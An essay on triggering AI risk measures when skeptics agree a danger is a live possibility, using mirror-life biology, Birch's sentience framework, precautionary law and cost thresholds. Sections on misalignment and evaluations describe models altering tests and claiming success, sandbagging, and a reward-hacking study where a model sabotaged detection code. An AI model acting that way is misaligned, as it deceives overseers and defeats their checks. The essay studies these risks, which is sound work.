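# Using agreement that an AI danger is possible, not proven, to trigger risk measures

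## Acting on an agreed possibility instead of an agreed fact

Experts disagree about whether AI systems have abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and about whether such systems might pursue aims their developers did not intend. One response is to wait until the experts agree that the danger is real before acting. Another is to act earlier, once even the skeptics grant that the danger is a *live possibility*. A live possibility may well be false, but it has enough evidence behind it that ignoring it in a decision would be irresponsible. A *bare possibility*, by contrast, is consistent with logic and known facts, but no evidence favors it. People who disagree about whether a hypothesis is true, but agree that it is a live possibility, have reached *agreement on possibility*. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the scientific form of this a meta-consensus.

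Biologists have recently acted on something close to it, in a case that has nothing to do with AI.

### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made it, but the research organization RAND says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might do so in the next 10 to 30 years.

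In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on the fact that immune systems depend on the handedness of molecules to recognize an invader. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting-up that normally precedes an immune response and do not reliably prompt antibodies. The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions should be able to as well. Together, these points suggest that mirror bacteria could infect an unusually wide range of species and spread with few predators to check them. The scientists wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans,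 but they did not claim that this was likely. IFLScience quoted one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, as saying that they lacked the information to estimate the risk definitively.

The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, as two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health. Some of the signatories had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers who had helped to found a network for building synthetic cells recalled starting work on a mirror cell around 2018. The US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team with a similar goal in 2019, according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist with a philanthropic grant to study biosecurity, described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman in February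 2022. According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Esvelt hoped Relman would say he was wrong, but Relman did not, and both later signed.

Most of the authors say they began as skeptics. That gives their worry some weight, since scientists seldom argue against their own projects without a reason. But people who come together to study a worry are not a representative sample of their field, so 38 converts do not show how many of their colleagues would also have changed their minds.

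Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not pose extraordinary dangers. They wanted funders to refuse research with that goal and rules to forbid it. They also wanted to keep anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

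Much of this has happened, though mostly as declarations. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders said they would not fund the work. In February 2026 Ireland reported that no major scientific body had yet imposed a moratorium. That July the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that ends federal funding for several kinds of high-risk life-science research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the policy, says that mirror life is among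 them and that no government had yet passed a law against the research.

Under the proposal for AI, developers and governments would do routinely what the biologists did once. They would decide in advance which measures to take when people who doubt a danger still agree that it is a real possibility. Once those people agreed, developers and governments would take the measures without waiting for proof.

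### Three things people can agree on

Disputes of this kind tend to conflate the claims that a danger is real, that it is a credible possibility, and that a particular measure is justified. The mirror-life case is useful because biologists take a different position on each claim.

Scientists do not agree that the danger from mirror life is real. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quoted Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who expected mirror bacteria to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and to survive poorly. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese symposia. At one of them, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa pointed out that mirror microbes could not swap genes with natural ones. They would therefore adapt slowly, and those that could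 not make some essential compound would probably die out before they evolved the ability. Furusawa thought the global threat might be relatively low.

More research would settle some of these questions. Immunologists could expose immune cells to mirror molecules without a living mirror organism, and Ireland reports that a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has listed low-risk experiments and offers grants for them. Other questions may be impossible to answer safely. MacKenzie and colleagues quote the notes of an expert meeting that the UK government held in January 2025, according to which many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life is created. Anyone who requires agreement that the danger is real before acting may therefore have to wait until someone has created mirror life.

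People can agree more easily that a danger is possible than that it is proven, because they don't have to change their estimates of how likely it is. Suppose one biologist gives an escaped mirror bacterium a 2% chance of spreading out of control and another gives it 50%. Both can still accept that the experiments on mirror proteins are evidence, that the bacterium's chemistry would make it resistant to viruses, and that a funder who ignored all this would be acting irresponsibly.

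Ellington may be an example. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop in Washington, attributes to him the suggestion that a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it might open a route to self-replication. (A ribosome is the machine in a cell that makes proteins.) He may have grown more worried since 2024, but a person who expects mirror bacteria to fare badly in the wild can still want research to stop a few steps before that expectation could be tested.

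None of this settles what to do. The Japanese Society for Cell Synthesis Research held a symposium on the question in September 2025, where a co-author of the *Science* article made the case for a ban. Members took the hazard seriously enough to agree that strict laboratory containment was essential. But Fujiwara and colleagues report that most saw no problem with creating mirror entities as long as these were controllable, such as fragile artificial cells. Part of the disagreement was about facts. Adamala and colleagues doubt that containment can last, because accidents happen in the best laboratories and a later engineer could remove whatever weakness the first one built in. They also expect only small benefits, whereas one speaker in Tokyo thought the benefits large. Some participants feared that regulations would be hard to lift. Most researchers in the room also resisted any red line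 that might cover their own work, which is a reason to give their verdict on a ban somewhat less weight.

Better evidence would narrow the disagreement over containment, but it might do little to settle the other disagreements. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, founding members of the US advisory board on biosecurity look back on years of debate over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They write that well-meaning and informed people often failed to agree because weighing risks against benefits is a question of value.

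Mirror life was also an easy case, so it is a poor guide to what will happen with AI. The organisms do not exist, few people had plans to make them, and chemists can produce the useful molecules by other means, so almost nobody lost much by stopping. AI systems already exist, they are valuable, and their developers compete. Ai Hasegawa, an artist who spoke at the Tokyo symposium, compared the two cases and pointed out that AI development sped up after the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments. In the American policy of July 2026, officials treated both mirror life and the use of AI in biology as possible dangers but chose very different measures. The policy cuts off money for mirror life, while for AI in biology it only sets up an interagency group to monitor advances, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring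 AI dangers* (2026) reports.

### Two kinds of hypothesis about AI

Claims that an AI system is dangerous come in two main kinds, and the evidence for them looks different.

A hypothesis of *dangerous capability* concerns what a model can do. For instance, a model might be able to guide someone with modest training through making a biological weapon, or break into computer systems that skilled defenders have hardened. Such capabilities would matter even if the model had no goals of its own, because a user might want to cause harm with them.

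A hypothesis of *misalignment* is that a model tends to pursue aims its developer did not intend. For example, a developer who wants working code might train a model by rewarding it when its code passes tests. The model may instead learn to make the tests pass by any available means, including altering them, and to describe the result as a success. This is a nuisance in a small programming task, but it could be much worse in a system that runs for days with access to a company's computers.

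One demonstration can establish that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, the remaining dispute is about how far that result carries over to real networks. Misalignment is harder to establish, because the same bad act could come from a misread instruction, a quirk of the test, or a settled tendency that will show up elsewhere. Skeptics and worriers can watch the same incident without changing their minds. This makes agreement that a model is misaligned especially hard to reach, so agreement that it might be is more useful as a basis for risk measures.

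### What a failed search shows

Developers and outside testers look for dangerous capabilities with *capability evaluations*, which measure how well a model does on tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. For biology, testers might ask the model why a laboratory procedure went wrong, or run a trial comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who do not. For hacking, they might build a practice network and have the model try to break into it.

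Testers learn much more when a model completes a dangerous task than when it fails, partly because rare successes are easy to miss. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, the chance that testers see no success in 100 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A user who made 500 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

Testers also don't get the best performance that anyone could get from a model. A model that fails a task may succeed with different instructions, the right software, more time, or further training on the subject. Testers have limited time before a release, while users can keep trying for as long as they like afterward. The tasks are only stand-ins for real use, so tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. A model that does badly on written questions about virology might still be a good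 laboratory adviser, and the reverse is just as possible.

A model may also score low on a test because it is not trying. A March 2026 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board defined AI deception as a system misleading people or other agents about what it knows, intends or can do. A model could mislead its testers about what it can do by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anyone who thinks a model could realistically be misaligned therefore has reason to trust its low scores less.

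### Who has to show what

If tests often leave the question open, the default matters a great deal. A *trigger* is a condition set in advance that, once met, requires a stated measure. In AI, the condition usually refers to a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that a company or law defines as requiring stronger safeguards. One such threshold might be the ability to substantially help someone with a basic biology degree make a weapon.

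Suppose the testers are unsure. The model scored higher than students on the written questions, but the laboratory trial was too small to be informative. Under a *rule-in standard*, safeguards apply only once someone has shown that the model is above the threshold, so the developer may release it as it is. Under a *rule-out standard*, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, so the same result obliges the developer to add them. Some AI companies applied safeguards on this basis in 2025 and 2026. Adamala and colleagues proposed the same default for mirror life when they asked for compelling evidence of safety before anyone goes ahead. A rule-in standard would have made little sense there because the decisive proof of danger might be an outbreak.

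A rule-out standard has a weakness because no developer can rule out every harm that somebody can imagine. A participant at the Tokyo symposium brought up the dihydrogen monoxide parody, which makes water sound like a deadly chemical by listing only its hazards. If a bare possibility were enough to trigger risk measures, everything would trigger them, and developers would soon learn to ignore the trigger. The standard therefore needs a prior judgment about which dangers deserve a threshold, and agreement on possibility can provide it. The developer then has to rule out only the dangers that skeptics also consider realistic possibilities.

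Acting on an agreed possibility requires someone to establish which dangers skeptics consider possible. The scientists who warned about mirror life used no formal procedure. They assembled a group, debated, and published, and critics can fairly ask who was left out. Three established procedures might do better. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), teams of scientists assess the published research and governments approve the summary line by line. Structured expert elicitation collects probability judgments from individual experts and combines them. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

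## What separates a live possibility from a bare one

The fullest account of how to act on an agreed possibility comes from the debate over which beings are *sentient*, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad. People disagree about crabs, insects, patients who do not respond after a brain injury, and perhaps some future AI systems. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch doubts that scientists will settle these questions soon and argues that governments should not wait until they do.

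Waiting for proof has already hurt people. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. After she recovered, she wrote that she had felt pain when staff used suction through her mouth and had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

### Sentience candidates

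Birch replaces the question of whether a system is sentient with the question of whether it is a *sentience candidate*, which people who hold rival theories can answer together. A system is a candidate if the evidence about it implies a realistic possibility of sentience "that it would be irresponsible to ignore" in policy decisions that affect the system, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

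On Birch's reading of the research, octopuses, crabs and adult insects qualify as sentience candidates. Spiders and insect larvae do not, but Birch calls them *investigation priorities* because more research could plausibly show that they qualify, and human activity may be putting them at risk. In such cases, Birch recommends urgent research instead of guessing which precautions might help.

The condition about rich evidence also matters for AI. Skeptics might accept that a model could be misaligned without anyone knowing whether closer monitoring, retraining or a delay would help. Researchers would then have reason to investigate quickly, but regulators would have little basis for choosing a measure.

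A realistic possibility, in Birch's sense, does not have to be likely. British officials use a standard scale for describing probability on which "realistic possibility" starts at 40%, a threshold Birch considers unwarranted. But Birch also rejects "inability to conclusively rule out" sentience as too low a bar, because scientists understand sentience so poorly that they could rule nothing out.

### The limits of reasonable disagreement

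Birch calls the range of views that can support a serious proposal the *zone of reasonable disagreement*. People leave it if they speculate without evidence or ignore the evidence there is. Someone who still insisted, with Descartes, that the pineal gland is the key to consciousness would be ignoring evidence, since damage to the gland disrupts daily rhythms but does not abolish sentience. People also leave the zone if they argue from abhorrent values, such as a wish to make animals suffer as much as possible. People within the zone can still disagree about brains, the nature of mind and ethics.

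Birch then proposes a meta-consensus on which brain mechanisms sentience might require. It covers five positions:

- Sentience requires mechanisms that only primates have.
- It requires the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain.
- In mammals it requires the neocortex, but other animals, such as birds, can have structures that do the same job.
- The midbrain, which is evolutionarily much older, can be enough, but only vertebrates are sentient.
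- The midbrain can be enough, and so can structures that do the same job in animals such as insects.

Scientists disagree about which of these positions is correct. Birch thinks they can agree that each has enough evidence to deserve attention in practical decisions, and that no position outside the range does.

The range is narrower than it may seem. It excludes the view that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, produces consciousness. Although the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, people born without one can develop otherwise normal cognition. Birch also excludes the view that sentience requires language, because patients who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterward what they experienced.

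Birch infers this agreement from published theories, not from a poll of scientists. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch and two other authors, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out that Birch later discusses reputable theorists who deny some of the "consensus" claims. The framework could survive that, because its definition of a candidate refers to evidence, not agreement, and the evidence for rival theories remains even if a scientist refuses to consider them. But if scientists do not agree, somebody else has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the framework is then much less appealing as a way around the dispute.

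### A separate decision about measures

Birch argues that it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause a candidate to suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Calling something a candidate does not settle which precautions to take, if any. If microscopic dust mites turned out to be candidates, people might still find no proportionate way to help them.

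Birch wants experts to judge whether a system is a candidate. A panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens, deliberating in groups of 10 to 25, would then judge the possible measures. Birch wants citizens to do this because it requires weighing values against each other, and experts have no special authority over values.

The panel applies four tests:

- *Permissibility in principle:* the measure must not violate absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, or the panel's deepest moral values.
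- *Adequacy:* the measure must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible option can do that, it must reduce the risk as much as the best of them would.
- *Reasonable necessity:* the measure must not impose harms or costs beyond what adequacy requires.
- *Consistency:* the measure must also be consistent.

Birch illustrates reasonable necessity with the European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides that scientists had credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies. Officials could have banned every synthetic pesticide, but they thought this excessive for the threat they had identified.

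The same division would suit AI. Specialists are well placed to judge whether a model might help somebody make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much delay or inconvenience the public should accept to reduce that risk.

### Can the framework stay neutral?

The journal *Animal Sentience* opened a symposium on the book with Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) and published 21 commentaries in 2026. One, by Daniel West, is about proceeding without a scientific meta-consensus. Another questions whether Birch can stay out of the theoretical dispute.

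In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), Lakhany argues that the framework cannot both stay neutral between theories and guide action. Birch allows *biopsychism*, the view that all living things are conscious, into the zone of reasonable disagreement, but excludes plants and single-celled organisms from candidacy by requiring evidence that a biopsychist considers irrelevant. Without that requirement, every living thing becomes a candidate and the framework gives no guidance, but keeping it means making the kind of theoretical commitment that the framework was supposed to avoid.

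The symposium's contents list shows no reply from Birch, but Birch's book anticipated part of this objection. A biopsychist can accept that only the five positions have enough evidence behind them now, while hoping that new evidence will widen the range. Birch adds that courts already set biopsychism aside when making grave decisions. For example, doctors may take organs from a brain-dead donor, and no court would hear an argument that the donor's living tissue might still be conscious.

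That reply works for biopsychists who regard their own view as speculative, but not for those who think brains and behavior are the wrong place to look for evidence. Birch can be neutral between theories that share a standard of evidence, but not about the standard itself, so Lakhany is right that the framework is not neutral.

Any similar standard for AI would also favor some views of the danger over others. Requiring evidence from tests puts the belief that a dangerous model would behave perfectly in every test until nobody could stop it at a disadvantage, whether or not that belief is true. Dropping the standard would be worse, because every well-behaved model, including the harmless ones, would then be equally suspect.

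Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong have a related worry about where evidence ends and speculation begins. Some scientists interpret certain findings as signs of sentience in plants and bacteria, and the reviewers ask why Birch dismisses this as speculation but treats midbrain theories as credible. They wrongly say that Birch puts biopsychism outside the zone. Birch's map of the zone includes it as a hypothesis, though Birch denies that it has enough evidence to guide policy. Their question still stands, because somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Birch concedes that different expert panels could easily disagree about where to draw the line among insects.

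### Which mistake to avoid

The advice to "err on the side of caution" is incomplete unless it specifies which error to avoid. Birch argues that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do it terrible harm, while treating an unfeeling thing as sentient often does much less harm, and of a kind that is easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong respond with the example of fishing, where caution can lead to opposite policies. Someone who most wants to avoid hurting fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence that they feel pain, but someone who most wants to avoid harming the people who catch, sell and eat fish will wait for stronger evidence.

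In the commentary *The varieties of precaution* (2026), Żuradzki asks Birch to justify this priority in a way that takes more account of the differences between domains. Żuradzki also wants a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, since they can lead to different policies, and asks in the subtitle whose attitudes are at issue.

Birch's argument about unequal harms does not automatically carry over to AI. Wrongly treating crabs as sentient might cost a restaurant the price of a stunning device, but wrongly judging an AI model dangerous could delay a useful medical tool for millions of people. The people who gain from a model's release are also often not the ones who would suffer most if it went wrong, so a developer might accept a risk that the public would refuse.

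Birch would leave such conflicts to the citizens' panel. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that ordinary citizens could learn enough about these technical disputes, and they expect panels to protect established human interests. They also worry that experts would control the agenda by choosing the options. Birch's proposal partly addresses this last worry, because officials would publish the options in advance and outside groups could force the panel to consider other feasible ones.

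Values also affect the experts' part of the work. Birch admits this, since "irresponsible to ignore" is partly a moral judgment. But the commentary *Sentience and society* in *Mind & Language* raises the concern that Birch's framework does not account enough for values within the science. Adenitire, in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), warns that seeking consensus may produce only minimal protection for animals. An AI trigger that depends on skeptics' agreement faces the same pressure, because the most reluctant participants can hold out for the weakest version.

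### Why a mere possibility is not enough

In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Birch imagined someone who tells people never to use antibacterial soap on a Tuesday because it causes the bacteria unbearable pain, but says Wednesdays are fine. Nobody can be certain that bacteria feel nothing, but the advice is unreasonable because no evidence favors it over the alternatives.

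The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls it a *mere possibility argument* when someone draws a conclusion about what to do solely because an action might have a certain consequence. In his 2004 article on nanotechnology, *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, he proposes checking whether an opposite effect is just as possible.

A bare possibility of catastrophe can usually be cited both for and against a measure. Someone might say that developers should delay a new AI model because it might cause a catastrophe. Someone else can answer that the delay might cause one, because the model might help find the drug that stops the next pandemic.

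A little algebra shows why raising the stakes does not help. Let *p* be the probability that a measure prevents a disaster and *q* the probability that it causes a disaster of the same size, *L*. If the measure costs *C*, its expected net benefit is (*p* − *q*)*L* − *C*. A person who knows only that both outcomes are possible has no grounds for thinking that *p* is larger than *q*. Making *L* enormous gives no reason to act, because *L* multiplies both probabilities. Strictly speaking, ignorance does not show that *p* and *q* are equal, but it gives nobody a reason to favor one side. (How far *p* must exceed *q* depends on what the measure costs, which is a separate calculation.)

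Evidence favors one of two opposing stories when it fits that story better than the other. For example, experiments on mirror proteins gave the results one would expect if mirror bacteria could cause infections. Those results don't support the opposite story someone could invent, that escaped mirror bacteria would save lives by crowding out dangerous natural ones.

In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), a paper on prediction under deep uncertainty, another philosopher, Gregor Betz, sorts hypotheses into three groups: those that researchers have shown to be consistent with what is known, those they have shown to be inconsistent with it, and those nobody has checked. The distinction is useful, since a supposed danger may still count as possible only because nobody has tried to refute it. Even a hypothesis shown to be consistent with what is known can be a bare possibility, because its opposite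 may be consistent with the same facts.

### What the law accepts

Judges and officials have had to make the same distinction in disputes about food and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000), EU institutions may act before the science is settled only if someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation could not determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Measures should be proportional, and officials should review them as new data arrive.

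Two years later an EU court applied this principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99). Farmers had been adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make their animals grow faster. The EU withdrew the drug's authorization because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued. The court held that officials could act without conclusive evidence, as long as the data available at the time adequately backed up the risk. They could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that had not been scientifically verified.

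Pfizer lost, even though the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk. The court allowed officials to depart from the committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had made a similar distinction in 1998, in the *Hormones* case. The United States and Canada had challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body set aside what it called "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that always remains because science can never prove that a substance will do no harm. It still allowed governments to rely on a minority opinion if it came from qualified and respected scientists.

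Europe lost that case because its evidence was too general. Some of the studies suggested that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine the residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth. People make the same mistake about AI when they treat evidence that models sometimes deceive as evidence that a particular model could cause a particular disaster.

These rules limit what governments may impose on others. A company that chooses to take precautions with its own model is free to act on weaker evidence.

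### A test for an AI hypothesis

The philosophical and legal standards suggest that a hypothesis about an AI danger is a live possibility if its proponents can state a causal path from the system to the harm, give some evidence for each step, and name a result that would refute the hypothesis.

Stating the path to harm lets other people see where a precaution could interrupt it, which meets Birch's condition about designing and assessing precautions. The evidence must bear directly on each step and favor it over its opposite. Specifying a result that would defeat the hypothesis guards against dogmatism. Ideally, researchers could obtain that result without causing the harm. If a path is plausible but one of its steps has no evidence, the hypothesis is better treated as a priority for investigation.

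A hypothesis that passes can still be improbable. If a path has four steps and each has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the whole path has a chance of about 6%.

One capability claim is that a model could enable a person with basic biology training to make a dangerous virus. This could happen if the model gives good practical advice, the advice helps a novice at the laboratory bench, the help covers the stages where novices would otherwise fail, and somebody who wants to cause harm gets past the model's safeguards.

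There is strong evidence that AI models can give good advice on laboratory problems. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) asked models and virologists difficult practical questions in *Virology Capabilities Test*. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly, while the experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. There is also some evidence that people with harmful aims exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed.

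The evidence that language models help with laboratory work is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomized trial with 153 novices. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

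This result is evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models were from mid-2025. The claim still looks like a live possibility, though a skeptic could reasonably say that the bench work needs more study first. A larger trial could refute the claim for a particular model if novices using that model without its safeguards did no better than a control group at the stages where novices usually fail.

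One claim about misalignment is that a model which learns to cheat during training may later undermine its developer's oversight. For that to happen, training would have to reward cheating, the model would have to learn to cheat, the habit would have to spread to other misconduct, and the model would have to act this way in real work with enough access to do damage.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested much of this path at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to help write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave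 well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

The claim has evidence for its early steps and some evidence for the spread to sabotage. The evidence for harm in real work is less direct, because the researchers had set up the conditions for cheating and the sabotage happened in a test. This makes the claim a live possibility but doesn't show how often such behavior would arise in ordinary training. An experiment could also refute the claim for a given training method, if a model learned to cheat and then showed no rise in other misconduct, including in long tasks where it works as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues came close to such a result. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the cheating largely stopped leading to other misconduct.

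A vaguer claim, that a model has hidden aims and will conceal them perfectly until it is too late, fails the test because no result could count against it. Its proponents could fix this by predicting, for instance, that the model will behave worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

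## How likely a danger must be before a measure is worth its cost

A hypothesis about AI can be a live possibility at a probability of 60% or 1%. Whether to act on it depends on what the action would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

### The action threshold

Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard against a single danger. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the danger is real. *L* is the loss if the danger is real and nobody does anything about it, *e* is the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, and *C* is the safeguard's cost. The safeguard saves *eL* if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, so on average it saves *peL*. It is worth buying when this average is greater than *C*, which means when

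*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the lowest probability of the danger at which the measure is worth its cost.

Suppose the danger would do $100 billion of damage and the safeguard would prevent half of it. If the safeguard costs $0.2 billion, the probability at which it breaks even is 0.2/(0.5 × 100), or 0.4%, so a developer who is 99% sure the danger is imaginary should still pay. If the safeguard costs $50 billion, it breaks even only if the danger is certain, and no lower probability can justify it on this harm alone.

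Agreement that a danger is possible is most useful when the threshold is low. If a skeptic puts the probability of the danger at 2% and a worrier puts it at 50%, both should want the $0.2 billion safeguard, and they can agree to buy it without settling their dispute. A $20 billion measure has a threshold of 40%, so they will disagree about it until one of them changes their mind.

However, another skeptic could accept that the danger is a real possibility, put its probability at 0.1%, and refuse even the cheap safeguard without contradicting themselves. Whoever sets a trigger therefore needs a rough idea of how low skeptics' estimates go, which is one reason to ask expert panels for probabilities.

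For AI, *C* includes the developer's spending and any harm the safeguard causes. If a safeguard delays a model that would have helped doctors, the harm to their patients belongs in *C*, and so does any new danger the safeguard creates. *e* depends partly on competitors. If a rival soon releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, the safeguard might prevent 5% of the loss instead of 50%, and the threshold would rise from 0.4% to 4%. *L* depends on whose losses count. A developer that expects to bear only $5 billion of the $100 billion loss would calculate a threshold of 8%, and might reject a safeguard that the public should want once the probability of the danger reaches 0.4%.

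Both *p* and *L* are hard to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that risk analysts usually start with a known list of things that can go wrong. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and mainly has to find out how often the drug causes it. Some harms that advanced AI could cause have never happened, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate their probabilities and losses. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal program asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta.

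Such exercises won't produce precise numbers for AI, but a decision about a cheap measure rarely needs them. If the threshold is 0.4%, the measure is worth its cost whether *p* is 3% or 30%.

### Waiting for a test

People who doubt a danger often want to learn more before paying for a measure. Suppose a test will show whether the danger is real. If the developer waits for the result, it will pay *C* only if the danger is real, but in that case a share *d* of the loss will occur before the result arrives.

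If the danger is real, the developer pays *C* either way, but waiting lets through *deL* of damage that the safeguard would have prevented. If the danger isn't real, waiting saves *C*. Acting now is therefore better when *p* × *deL* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/(*deL*)

The left-hand side is the odds that the danger is real. For the $0.2 billion safeguard with *d* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2/(0.1 × 0.5 × 100), or 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.8%. The option to wait has raised the threshold almost tenfold. The skeptic at 2%, who would have bought the safeguard if the choice were now or never, should prefer to wait for the test. (The formula assumes that the safeguard would still be worth buying after a bad result. The $50 billion measure would not be.)

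The threshold is very sensitive to *d*. It is about 0.8% if half of the loss occurs before the result and about 29% if only a hundredth does. If none of the loss occurs before the result, waiting adds no loss and is always at least as good as acting now.

Fast progress in AI tends to make *d* larger. If a test takes six months, millions of people may have used the model before the result arrives, and the developer may already have replaced it with a stronger one.

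A loss also counts toward *d* if it becomes unavoidable before the result, even if the harm comes later. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy that later safeguards will not reach. Restricting publication is then a now-or-never choice, and the lower threshold of 0.4% applies again. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can add safeguards later or withdraw the model, so *d* may be small.

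The formula also counts all of *C* as lost once the developer commits to the safeguard, which overstates the cost of reversible measures. Suppose the safeguard is extra monitoring, and the developer can stop it and avoid 90% of the cost if the test clears the model. Then only $0.02 billion is at risk, and the threshold falls from 3.8% back to 0.4%.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that waiting is worthwhile only if it brings information. Tests of AI models often end without a clear answer, so a developer who waits may suffer extra losses from the delay and still not know whether the danger is real.

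### Irreversible harms and irreversible safeguards

Economists studied the value of waiting in the 1970s, with conservation in mind. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year showed that people should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step if they expect to learn more later, even if they are not risk-averse. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called *quasi-option value*.

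The OECD gives the example of a forest that people could clear for farming. If they commit today to preserving it forever, they get benefits of 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. If they keep it for now and decide later, they still get 320 if the information is there, but they can clear the land and get 140 if it isn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, waiting raises the average benefit from 190 to 230. If they clear the forest today, they can never get the 320.

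Quasi-option value may have a modest effect in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of learning more about a risk doesn't always favor precaution. They compared two societies that consume a substance whose harm builds up over time, as with carbon dioxide. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. That society has a reason to cut back less now, because it can respond more efficiently once it knows more. It also has a reason to cut back more, because the news may be bad and limiting its exposure now would leave it better off.

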